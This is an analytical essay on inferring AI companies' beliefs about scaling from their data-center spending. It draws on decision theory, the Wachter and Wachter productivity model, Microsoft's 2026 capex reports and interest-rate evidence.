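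Unlike a shopper buying an apple, a company ordering a data center doesn't know what the building will earn, so its choice depends on both how likely it thinks the various outcomes are and how much it wants them. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to infer a probability from such a choice. In one of his examples, a traveller thinks he is on the right road and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. Suppose the wrong road would delay him by an hour. If he would spend up to 15 minutes going to ask, but no more, he must think there is a 15 in 60 chance that he is wrong, which makes him 75% confident that he is on the right road.

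The statistician Leonard Savage developed the general theory in 1954. He showed that if a person can rank every possible bet, and the ranking meets certain consistency conditions, the person acts as if they multiply the value of each outcome by a personal probability and choose the bet with the highest total. Savage isolated the probabilities by holding the prize fixed. Someone who would rather have $100 if it rains tomorrow than $100 if it snows thinks rain is more likely, and an observer can infer this without knowing what $100 is worth to them. The conditions don't require the person's probabilities to be accurate.

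Outsiders see an AI company choose between keeping its money and constructing a building whose earnings they can only guess, not between two bets with the same prize. This makes the company's confidence hard to infer, just as the confidence of Ramsey's traveller would be if nobody knew how much time the wrong road would waste. If he would spend at most 15 minutes asking for directions, that implies 75% confidence in his road if a mistake would waste one hour, and 95% if it would waste five.

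### Why the same choice fits different beliefs

Economists call this an identification problem, because more data of the same kind would not solve it. In the standard statement of the problem for beliefs, *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argues that a person's choices are often consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers usually get around this by assuming the expectations they need.

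One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money, say $100, with a second player. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. In experiments many proposers offer half, and researchers had taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. But a proposer who cares only about himself would also offer half if he thought that an offer of $25 had a one in three chance of acceptance and that an offer of $50 was sure to succeed. The $25 offer would leave him $75 a third of the time, or $25 on average, while the even split would leave him $50. Manski works through six types of proposer, combining two goals with three sets of expectations, and four of the six offer half.

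A second example is students deciding whether to stay in education. If students ignore their own ability when estimating what a degree will earn them, a researcher who assumes they account for it can wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a hyperscaler forecasts from its order book, but an observer assumes it forecasts from research results. If its spending doesn't change after a disappointing new model, the observer might conclude that it doesn't care whether models improve.

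Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with their choices. AI companies almost never give shareholders a probability that scaling will continue, and they have reasons to sound confident. Their executives mostly talk to investors about revenue. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, defended the company's capex in October by predicting that its cloud division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta said that it expects to run Muse, its personal AI agent, more than ten times as efficiently within a year, which would make Muse profitable once sales reach scale. Fitzgerald counted how often each company mentions superintelligence and found no mentions by Amazon or Alphabet. Taken at their word, these companies are spending on a belief about revenue rather than capability.

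### A project that costs 100

Suppose a data center costs 100. It returns 400 if scaling continues, meaning that models keep getting clearly better with more compute, and otherwise it returns nothing. A company that puts the chance of success at p expects to get back 400p on average, so building makes sense if

400p > 100, or p > 25%.

This 25% is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of success at which the investment is worth making. In a case this simple, it equals the cost divided by the payoff, assuming both sums are in today's money and the company cares only about the average result.

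An observer who knows these numbers and sees the company build learns that its p is above 25%, but not how far above. The company would build at a p of 30%, where the expected profit is 20, and also at 90%, where it is 260. At 30%, it would be building even though it thought it would probably lose its whole investment.

Outsiders usually don't know the payoff either. A company that expects success to return 1,000 should build at any probability above 10%, while one that expects only 200 needs more than 50%. So the first company may build if it gives scaling a 15% chance, while the second declines at 45%. An observer judging by their spending would wrongly conclude that the first company has more confidence in scaling. Existing customers and borrowed money can lower the threshold, while rivals and the fear of bankruptcy can raise or lower it.

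The number of data centers a company builds can give a more precise estimate of its belief. Suppose the company can build up to three at 100 each, and that if scaling continues the first returns 400, the second 200 and the third 125. Their thresholds are 25%, 50% and 80%. If the company builds two and stops, it reveals a belief between 50% and 80%, which is much more informative than the single purchase. But this inference works only if returns fall from one data center to the next and the observer knows how fast. If every data center would return 400, building ten would reveal no more about the company's belief than building one.

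Price increases can also help reveal a belief. If the cost rises from 100 to 160, the payoff stays at 400 and the company still builds, its p must be above 40%. Similarly, hyperscalers kept buying components in 2026 as prices rose. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported $41 billion of capex for the quarter, including the effect of the higher prices. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that Microsoft was selling much of the new capacity under newer contracts whose prices could reflect the extra cost. If the payoff also rises, from 400 to 640, the threshold is still 25%. Here too, an outsider can see the purchase but has to guess how much the buyer expects to earn from it.

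Companies can also spend in stages. If 20 of the 100 goes to land and a building and 80 to chips, and the company can wait to order the chips until it knows whether scaling has continued, it risks only 20 to gain 300. The threshold for starting is then 20/320, or about 6%. When an analyst asked in July how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt, Hood said that chips are the largest part of its capex and have fairly short lead times, so Microsoft can slow its orders if demand changes, and that it can also change the timing of much of the construction. No real company gets such a clear answer about scaling before it orders chips, so the threshold for an empty shell is somewhere between 6% and 25%. That is lower than the threshold for the same site with chips already on order, so construction without a chip order is weaker evidence that the company believes in scaling.

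### How much likelier is the spending?

An observer who can't pin down the payoffs can still ask how much likelier the spending is from a company that believes in scaling than from one that doubts it. Let a believer be a company that thinks scaling will probably continue, and a doubter one that thinks it probably won't. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of belief after seeing it build = odds before × (chance that a believer builds ÷ chance that a doubter builds).

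Consider an observer who starts with even odds that a company believes in scaling, then sees it build. If a believer would build with probability 0.9 and a doubter with probability 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities is 9, and the observer should now be 90% sure that the company is a believer. If a doubter would build with probability 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, and the observer should be only 60% sure. The table gives other cases, all keeping the believer's probability at 0.9.

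| Chance that a doubter builds | Company builds, starting from 50% | Company builds, starting from 20% | Company declines, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 69% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 43% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 27% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 20% | 50% |

Arguments from AI spending usually focus on the 0.9, the probability that a company that believes in scaling would build. But how strongly building indicates belief depends mainly on the probability that a doubter would also build. That probability may well be large, because a company at 30% in the earlier example is a doubter by this definition and still builds.

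In the last column, where doubters build 60% of the time, seeing a company build raises the observer's estimate from 50% to 60%, but seeing it decline lowers the estimate to 20%. In a boom in which most companies would build regardless of their views on scaling, a decision to hold back is therefore more informative than a decision to build.

These likelihoods have to be estimated, because there is no sample of AI companies known to doubt scaling whose spending we could count. Two careful observers could put the probability that a doubter would build a given data center at 0.2 and 0.7, and so disagree about what the data center shows. But they can look for conduct that a doubter would avoid, such as signing a 15-year lease when a five-year lease was available at a slightly higher rent. A doubter would pay a little more for the chance to leave earlier. The recent shift among hyperscalers towards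 five-year leases removes some of that evidence.

### When suppliers set the figure

A purchase depends on what sellers can deliver as well as on what the buyer wants. Suppose the company that could build three data centers finds that the local grid can power only two. An observer who thinks the company chose to stop at two will conclude that its belief in scaling is below 80%, when it might be 95%. The lower limit of 50% still holds, because the company chose to build the second one. In a shortage, spending can therefore show the minimum strength of a belief but not the maximum.

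In October 2026, Microsoft reported capex of $45.2 billion for the quarter to September, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, and lowered its estimate for the calendar year from $175 billion to $170 billion. Hood said on the call that "some third-party capacity deliveries we expected in Q1 were delayed" (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay*). The third parties are smaller cloud companies that rent servers to Microsoft. Some of the contracts slipped into the first half of 2027, when Microsoft expects its capex to grow faster, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). By this account, Microsoft postponed the $5 billion rather than cancelled it.

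An executive who has missed a forecast has a reason to blame a supplier, but other evidence also points to a shortage. Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the same quarter, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. Hood forecast more than $50 billion of capex for the next quarter and told analysts "We still have demand that exceeds supply", as Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. She had said much the same for at least a year. In October 2025 she said "We know we're behind. We do need to spend" (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft was also rationing chips, which is stronger evidence than Hood's statements. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reports that Microsoft was giving chips to its own Copilot assistant ahead of paying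 Azure customers, which it would have no reason to do if it had chips to spare.

However, Microsoft may have caused some of the delay itself. One of the late suppliers was reportedly IREN, a former cryptocurrency miner from which Microsoft has agreed to rent $9.7 billion of servers in Texas. Microsoft's request for upgraded networking equipment there pushed the start date for some of the capacity into January or February, according to a CNBC report relayed in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). A buyer desperate for chips might have accepted the old equipment. The share of the $5 billion due to IREN is unknown.

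According to *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, Bloomberg reported in November that some senior Microsoft executives regretted their deals with these suppliers, and that the company was leaving projects it thought risky and debating whether to sign new ones. In October, Microsoft had dropped plans to rent a British data center from the cloud company Nscale after delays in connecting the site to the grid. Microsoft has not confirmed that it is reviewing its suppliers.

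If Microsoft had lost faith in AI, it would probably have lowered its forecast for the following quarter too, but it forecast a rise. Its reported remorse is about delays, regulation and cost at particular projects, which would be frustrating whether or not it still believed in AI. By the likelihood test, then, the cut is very weak evidence that Microsoft has come to doubt scaling or demand. The cut is also a less clear example of unmet demand than Hood's explanation suggests, because Microsoft's selectiveness seems to have contributed to it along with supplier delays.

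An earlier drop in Microsoft's capex forecast came from an accounting change. In July the company lowered its figure for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion, as 陆 (2026) reports in *微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元*. Microsoft now assumes that its data centers last 25 years instead of 15, so fewer of its future leases will cover most of a building's life and count as capex. Hood told analysts that the company's investment plans were otherwise unchanged. The accounting change therefore explains $15 billion of the $20 billion difference between the original forecast and October's $170 billion.

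Scarcity can also inflate orders. A buyer that expects to receive half of what it orders has a reason to order twice as much. This affects commitments more than capex, so during a shortage capex may understate what companies want, while commitments may overstate it.

### Whose belief?

Savage's theory is about one person with one set of probabilities. *Preferences* allows a group to hold a preference, but people in a company can disagree, and then what its decision reveals depends on how it decides. In the project with the 25% threshold, suppose the head of research gives scaling a 60% chance, the chief executive 40% and the finance chief 15%. If the chief executive decides alone, the company builds, and its decision reveals only the chief executive's belief. If any of the three can veto the project, the company doesn't build. Under that rule, a finished data center would be much stronger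 evidence of belief in scaling, because all three would have to put the chance above 25%.

Outsiders can sometimes tell which rule applies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its spending is largely evidence of what he believes. Microsoft has no such shareholder. If Bloomberg's report is right, some senior people there regret deals that still count towards the company's rising spending.

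One person can also hold both views. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts in July that "all of us are reading this 1873", referring to the year a railway-building boom ended in a financial panic. He expected ups and downs but thought the long-term shift towards AI was clear. His remarks roughly fit someone whose confidence is well above the threshold but far from certainty.

Investors and lenders may believe something different. Meta's shares fell in October after it forecast a surge in capex and said that its cash flow after expenses had turned negative, Herrera reports. Amazon's investors were also disappointed, although Jassy had called AI a once in a lifetime opportunity and assured them, "We can fund this plan." Shareholders who dislike a plan can sell, but the company keeps spending, so its capex doesn't show that its owners agree with it. Lenders decide on each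 loan, and one who accepts 8% interest must be nearly certain of being repaid. But if the repayment would come from a rich tenant whether or not models keep improving, the loan shows what the lender believes about the tenant.

This matters most when one company builds the data center and another trains the models. According to Herrera, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses them. Microsoft can build for that contract without any opinion about scaling, as long as it expects Anthropic to pay. Anthropic's commitment is better evidence of a belief in scaling, because its own researchers run the experiments, but only if the amount is large enough to require some optimism. This contract comes to about $7 billion a year, less than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a single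 quarter, so it could honor the agreement without growing. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to grow to honor the more than $1 trillion they have together promised the big cloud providers.

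## What hyperscaler spending implies if the firms are maximising value

To infer a belief from spending, an observer has to assume what the spender is trying to achieve. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, who works at the investment firm Point72, assume that the five hyperscalers want to maximise their value and keep investing until the last dollar just breaks even. On that assumption, they calculate that the AI sector must have become about 2.7 times more productive for the spending of 2024 to 2027 to make sense.

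### Why capital follows productivity

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector, represented by the five firms, and everything else. Each sector produces output Y from its capital K:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

Here z is productivity, and α determines how quickly extra capital becomes less useful. They set α at one third, a common choice for whole economies. Doubling capital alone then raises output by 26%, while doubling both capital and productivity doubles output.

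A firm that maximises its value buys capital until an extra dollar's worth earns just enough each year to cover its loss of value and the return that investors require. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value a year and that investors require 15%, so the last dollar must earn 40 cents. With r for the required return and δ for depreciation, the condition is

α × (z / K)^(1−α) = r + δ

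Productivity and capital appear in the condition only as the ratio z/K. If productivity doubles and the right-hand side stays at 40 cents, the firm must double its capital to meet the condition again. Capital therefore grows in the same proportion as productivity. The required return affects how much capital the firm wants at any moment, but it cancels out of the growth calculation, so the result is the same whether investors demand 10% or 25%.

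This avoids the problem that outsiders don't know a company's threshold for investing, but it works only if the threshold hasn't changed. If the required return had fallen from 15% to 10%, cheaper money would explain part of the spending, and the implied productivity gain would drop from 2.7 to 2.2. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen. An increase to 20% would raise the implied gain to 3.2.

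### From $2,452 billion to 2.7

The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace the 25% of their capital that wore out that year, they owned $620 billion of capital ($155 billion ÷ 0.25). Wachter and Wachter then suppose that productivity rose by a factor of m shortly before 2024 and that the firms immediately increased their capital to match.

In the first year the firms replace $155 billion of worn-out capital and buy another 620 × (m − 1) to reach the new target. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock, which costs 155 × m. The total has to match the $2,452 billion that the firms have spent or are likely to spend from 2024 to 2027:

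155 + 620(m − 1) + 3 × 155m = 2,452

Solving this gives m = 2.69. The capital stock grows by the same multiple, from $620 billion to about $1.67 trillion.

The 2.7 figure applies to AI capital, not to the whole economy, as Jessica Wachter stressed on a conference call in June (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment*, 2026). When productivity jumps, the existing capital produces 93% more, and the firms then add capital until an extra dollar again earns 40 cents. Total output and capital both end up at 2.7 times their original levels, so the figure doesn't mean that each chip earns 2.7 times as much. Economists more often measure total factor productivity, the extra output from the same inputs, which rises by a factor of 1.9.

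In this model, productivity, z, rises when anything lets the sector sell more from the same capital, so a rise in z is not a scaling law either. Better models would raise it, but so would faster chips, higher prices or a rush of new customers for existing models. If models stopped improving in 2027 but companies were still finding uses for them, productivity could easily rise 2.7-fold. Wachter and Wachter also assume the diminishing returns in the formula. They did not estimate from AI data that doubling the capital raises output by 26%, and that figure is unrelated to the 3.4% by which doubling compute cuts loss on the 2020 curve.

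### The growth scenarios

To infer economic growth from investment, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a further jump of the same size in 2029 and another 50% chance of one in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI share of output | Extra GDP growth by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

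The extra growth is cumulative and comes on top of ordinary growth. AI's share of output before the boom is about 3%.

Only the moderate scenario comes mainly from the investment data. The 50% figure represents ignorance. Jessica Wachter said on the call that "nobody knows", and 50% is the most uncertain probability for an event that either happens or doesn't. Weighting the three outcomes by their probabilities gives average extra growth of 26%, but this depends heavily on the 50% figure. The call's host, Teddy Downey, suggested that 30% might be more realistic, which would cut the average to 16%. With a 10% chance each year, it would be 8 or 9%. The hyperscalers' spending through 2027 would be the same in every case, because in the model nobody foresees these later booms until 2028.

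The paper's headline figure of about 7% long-run growth a year comes from another source, the stock market. In May 2026, S&P 500 companies' dividends were worth 1.06% of their share prices. If investors require a return of about 8% a year after inflation, dividends must grow about 7% a year to make up the difference. Wachter and Wachter attribute that growth to AI and calculate that it requires a 4% chance of a boom each year after 2030. Companies also return cash by buying back shares, so counting only dividends understates what shareholders receive and makes the required growth look too high.

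The conversion from capital into power is even less reliable. Wachter and Wachter use $12.5 billion per gigawatt and find that the moderate scenario ends with 141 gigawatts of AI data centers. At the roughly $55 billion per gigawatt that Jensen Huang quoted, the same capital would buy 32 gigawatts.

### Do the premises hold?

A listener on the June call said the paper seemed to assume that the investments are rational. Jessica Wachter agreed. She said the firms might be investing because "they just want to invest", which would be a problem for the argument, but pointed out that the largest American companies have mostly allocated capital well over the past 20 years. The calculation therefore can't show that the spending is wise. Wachter and Wachter write that it identifies the boom managers believe has occurred, and that the managers could be wrong.

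The break-even premise probably matters less. If a firm held back capacity to keep its prices high, it would earn more than 40 cents on its last dollar, and productivity would need to have risen by more than 2.7 times to explain the same spending. If it accepted losses to keep customers away from a rival, a smaller rise would explain the spending.

The idea that the firms are only catching up with a gain they already have is harder to defend, because companies also build for gains they expect. In the model, a 50% chance of another boom raises the capital that firms want by 78%, from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, before that boom arrives. Under the same equations, firms whose productivity had not risen at all would still want 2.7 times as much capital if they saw a 50% chance of a 4.9-fold jump the next year, or a 25% chance of a tenfold one. So the spending fits both a gain that the firms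 have already seen in their sales and a gamble on a much larger one. This is Manski's identification problem again, and Wachter and Wachter resolve it by assuming that almost nobody expected the later booms.

The starting capital stock is a guess based on a single year's spending. The table shows what happens to the multiple under other assumptions.

| Capital in 2022 | What it assumes | Implied multiple |
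|---|---|---|
| $310 billion | Half of the spending was unrelated to AI and stays constant | 4.4 |
| $413 billion | Spending had been growing by 20% a year | 3.8 |
| $620 billion | Wachter and Wachter's main case | 2.7 |
| $1,033 billion | Capital loses 15% of its value a year, not 25% | 2.2 |
| $1,240 billion | The firms owned twice as much as in the main case | 1.6 |

The assumption of a steady state is doubtful for 2022. Amazon had just expanded its warehouses to handle the pandemic's online shopping, and it cut its capex by $11 billion the next year. If spending had been growing quickly until then, the firms owned less than $620 billion of capital and the multiple should be higher. But buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, which lowers the multiple. Wachter and Wachter allow for this in an appendix, where the 15% depreciation rate gives 2.22, but they keep 2.7 as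 their main estimate. For the multiple to be 1, meaning no productivity gain, the firms would have needed $2.45 trillion of capital in 2022, about four times the estimate. The size of the multiple is therefore fairly uncertain, but there is little doubt that it is above 1.

The estimate for 2027 makes up more than 40% of the $2,452 billion. If spending that year only matched the June forecast for 2026, the multiple would be 2.4, and if we count only the years through 2026, it is about 2.0. News since June supports the 2027 estimate. Fitzgerald expects the four firms other than Oracle to spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Using that figure and those firms' October guidance, with Oracle's figures unchanged, raises the four-year total to about $2.5 trillion, and the multiple stays at 2.7.

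The timing of the spending has a larger effect. Firms in the model do nearly half of their buying in the first year, while the real firms are doing nearly half of theirs in the last. Tracking the actual spending year by year, with 25% depreciation, gives a stock of $2.16 trillion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the starting level. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge in a footnote that later spending implies a bigger boom.

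They also run the calculation for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor. The results are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. These are poor measures of how strongly each company believes in AI, because they also reflect what each business looked like at the start. Oracle's is the highest largely because it spent only $5 billion in 2022, when it was still mainly a software company, and Amazon's is the lowest partly because its starting capital stock includes many warehouses.

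### The profit that the data centers must earn

The same inputs imply that the hyperscalers need about $667 billion of gross profit a year, meaning revenue minus running costs but before depreciation, to earn the required 40% on $1.67 trillion of capital. Of this, $417 billion replaces worn-out equipment and $250 billion goes to investors. The $2.16 trillion stock calculated from actual spending would need about $865 billion. With lower rates of 15% for depreciation and 8% for the return, the requirement is still around $620 billion.

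The 2022 capital already had to earn $248 billion on the same terms, so the boom accounts for about $420 billion of the main figure. For comparison, Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year in revenue in early 2026, more than double the rate a year before. Oracle expected its cloud infrastructure revenue to grow from $18 billion to $144 billion in four years. These are revenue figures, so the profits are smaller.

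Some commentators conclude from sums like these that the hyperscalers must expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, within a few years. They reason from what customers could pay. If AI can help with work for which American employers pay $8.5 trillion a year, and the hyperscalers receive a third of what their customers save, the customers would have to save $2 trillion, or 24% of those wages, to produce $667 billion for the hyperscalers. If the hyperscalers received only a tenth, the customers would have to save 79%. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business had historically kept about 2.2% of the value they created. At that rate, AI would have to create around $30 trillion of value a year, which is close to US GDP.

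The $667 billion follows from the spending, the depreciation rate and the required return. The later estimates depend on assumptions about customers that can't be confirmed from the spending. Wages in one country also don't limit what the firms can earn, because Alphabet and Meta can earn the money from advertising, all five firms sell abroad, and people may pay for things that save no labor. Even if the 24% is right, it describes very useful software that leaves most of the work to people, and a company could plan for that without expecting AGI.

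Uncertainty makes the case somewhat stronger. The $667 billion is the average the firms need across possible outcomes, so if they gave success a 50% chance and expected nothing from failure, success would have to bring in $1.3 trillion a year.

But a comparison in Wachter and Wachter's paper suggests that the firms are not acting on AGI forecasts with much confidence. Dario Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by about 2028. Wachter and Wachter value this as 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times what they expect the AI sector to produce at the end of 2027, and reaching it would take roughly three more booms. In their model, capital grows in line with output, so the hyperscalers would then want around $37 trillion of capital. The firms' likely spending in 2027 is about 3% of that. Shortages of chips and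 power would prevent them from buying so much, so the comparison can't rule out that they believe Amodei's forecast. It does mean that their spending so far can be explained without assuming they believe it.

### Acemoglu's estimate and Cahn's gap

The lowest prominent forecast of AI's economic effect comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would profitably take over or assist about 4.6% of work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 14% on average. He multiplied these figures to forecast a rise of roughly 0.7% in total factor productivity over the whole decade.

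Wachter and Wachter describe their moderate scenario, with 5% extra growth, as an order of magnitude higher than Acemoglu's figure. The gap is smaller when only productivity is compared, because their figure also includes growth from the added capital and Acemoglu's does not. A 93% productivity gain in a sector that makes up 3.1% of the economy raises total output by 2.9%, about four times Acemoglu's figure.

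Acemoglu's forecast and the investment data could both be right, since he forecasts what AI will do and the data reflect what managers expect. The managers may be wrong and lose money. The hyperscalers could also earn $667 billion without much economic growth if they took the business from other sellers. However, Acemoglu's low estimate of how much work AI could do has become much harder to defend, because it rests on experiments with the AI of 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models. His argument that companies adopt AI slowly even where it works is less dated.

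In his 2025 essay *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, the technology investor David Cahn argued that the probability of AGI implied by total data center capex was diverging from the probability implied by scientists' reasoning. Spending was rising even though GPT-5 had brought only incremental progress and several well-known researchers had pushed back their forecasts. He wrote that only AGI could justify the 100 to 250 gigawatts then under discussion.

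Cahn doesn't explain how to get a probability from capex, and the calculations above show that the same spending is consistent with many probabilities. He was discussing proposals for the coming decade, many of which were not binding. The scientific half of his gap has also changed, because pretraining, which he took to be running out, is improving again at OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put AGI at around 2028, compared with about 2060 four years earlier. Researchers as a group have forecast later dates. A survey of 2,778 of them, published in 2024, gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, so researchers' opinion was moving in the same direction as the spending.

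Cahn contrasted Microsoft and Amazon, which he saw as focused on adoption, with Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, whose behaviour he thought only a belief in AGI could explain. A year later, Amazon has the largest capex budget of them all, and Microsoft's implied multiple is well above Meta's. If he was right about their motives, companies that mainly expect to sell existing AI are spending as heavily as those betting on AGI.

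### What interest rates add

Capex reflects the expectations of a few companies. Interest rates reflect those of everyone who saves or borrows, and for several years economists have used them as a check on claims about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider AI that either speeds up growth about tenfold or wipes out humanity. People who expect to be far richer have little reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have even less. With fewer savings available, borrowers must pay more, so either belief should raise real interest rates, the rates left after subtracting inflation. A simple version of the rule is

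real rate = ρ + x + θg

where ρ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With θ at 1, an expected rise in growth from 2% to 30% adds 28 percentage points to the rate. Even if that growth began only 20 years from now, average growth over the next 30 years would be about 11%, and a 30-year rate should be some 9 points higher.

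Rates are far below that level. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

The test is much better at detecting certainty than a moderate probability. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that within 30 years AI will either kill them or make them so rich that a bond's repayment is worth nothing to them. They would pay 10% less for the bond, which would raise its yearly yield by only about 0.35 points. A 50% chance would raise it by 2.3 points. Basil Halperin is similarly cautious in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from March. He thinks markets are not predicting 30% growth with strong confidence, but that 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates.

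At the time of the interview, the US 30-year real rate was 2.75%, which Halperin called the highest in 20 to 25 years. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that it was around 3% by August, and *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reports that even the 10-year rate was at 2.95% in December. The theory predicts an increase, but there are more ordinary explanations. Robertson's sources mention the US budget deficit of around 6% of GDP, expected rate increases by central banks, and the hyperscalers' own borrowing. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. If their borrowing is pushing up rates, the increase partly reflects the same data center spending and is not independent evidence about AI.

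Analysts disagree about how much AI has to do with high long-term interest rates. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be expecting an AI productivity boom. Two drops in confidence about AI in the autumn offered a rough test, though a day and a week of trading can't settle the question. In October, the 10-year Treasury yield fell by 0.09 percentage points in a day despite two bad inflation reports. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the fall to fears for growth. When AI shares fell again in November, the 10-year rate that markets expect ten years from now did not fall, and Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, concludes that government debt is to blame for high long-term rates.

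*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses a larger sample, since extended to 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that moved Metaculus forecasts of AGI earlier. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should have risen. Under a standard model, the falls would mean that good news about AI made investors expect annual growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower, or see a slightly lower chance of catastrophe or limitless wealth.

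Other explanations are at least as plausible. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that investors might accept a lower yield on US government debt because faster growth would make it easier to repay. AI might also enrich mainly shareholders, making everyone else keener to hold safe bonds. In the model of *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Because theories disagree about whether AI would raise or lower rates, low rates are weaker evidence against transformative AI than they seemed in 2023, and the rise in 2026 is weak evidence for it. The movements around model releases do suggest that bond investors are paying attention to AI.

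The boom that Wachter and Wachter infer from capex would barely raise interest rates. In their calculations for moderately cautious investors, the moderate scenario raises the safe rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Even when AI makes up the whole economy, the increase is only about half a point, because the uncertainty also makes investors want more safe assets. Government bond yields could rise by less than that, or fall, because faster growth would make the debt easier to repay.

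## Chips for training or chips for serving customers

Wachter and Wachter's figures are equally consistent with companies expecting better models and with companies facing more demand than their chips can serve. If customers already want more of today's models than anyone can supply, building makes sense even for a firm that thinks models have stopped improving. This explanation has the best evidence of any rival account of the spending, because the customers plainly exist. How much of the spending it explains depends on what share of the chips serves those customers rather than research.

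### How existing demand lowers the threshold

The data center that costs 100 and returns 400 if scaling continues has a threshold of 25% because failure returns nothing. Suppose instead that serving today's models earns back 80 whatever happens to scaling, and that better models would earn another 400 on top. Only 20 is then at risk, and building makes sense if

80 + 400p > 100, or p > 5%.

A company that thought scaling had a one-in-15 chance of succeeding would build. If existing demand returned 50, the threshold would be a 12.5% chance. If it returned 100 or more, the company would build whatever it thought of scaling, so the purchase would not be evidence of its view.

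The 80 is less certain than it looks, because if models stopped improving, rivals would catch up with the leader and compete on price. Amodei told Patel that a company that only served its current models would soon fall behind and lose its customers. Something like a mild version of this happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts cost it roughly $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks its models had compared poorly with OpenAI's for a while, though he also mentions a possible seasonal dip.

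So a single developer can't count on the 80 unless it keeps doing research. A hyperscaler is better placed because it can rent its chips to whichever developer is ahead. If a plateau in progress would cut the 80 to 40, the threshold is about 14%, still well below the original 25%.

### Who the hyperscalers' customers are

Hyperscalers have good evidence of demand. Alphabet and Microsoft reported strong cloud growth in October, and Miller (2026) attributes it to AI in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*. The shortage that led Microsoft to ration its chips also affects developers. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that data center delays could force Anthropic to limit customers' use of its models.

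But OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than half of the big cloud providers' roughly $2 trillion order backlog. The backlog measures future orders, and the share of today's capacity that the two companies rent is harder to establish. OpenAI's 2025 accounts give some idea of it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* recounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts and the *Financial Times* verified them. Around $16 billion of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, whose whole AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year by early 2026. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the payments may include more than rent.

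An order from a bank that wants an AI model to read contracts reflects demand for today's models. An order from Anthropic could reflect the same kind of demand from its own customers, or it could be for experiments on a model that doesn't exist yet. So how developers use the chips matters even for judging the hyperscalers.

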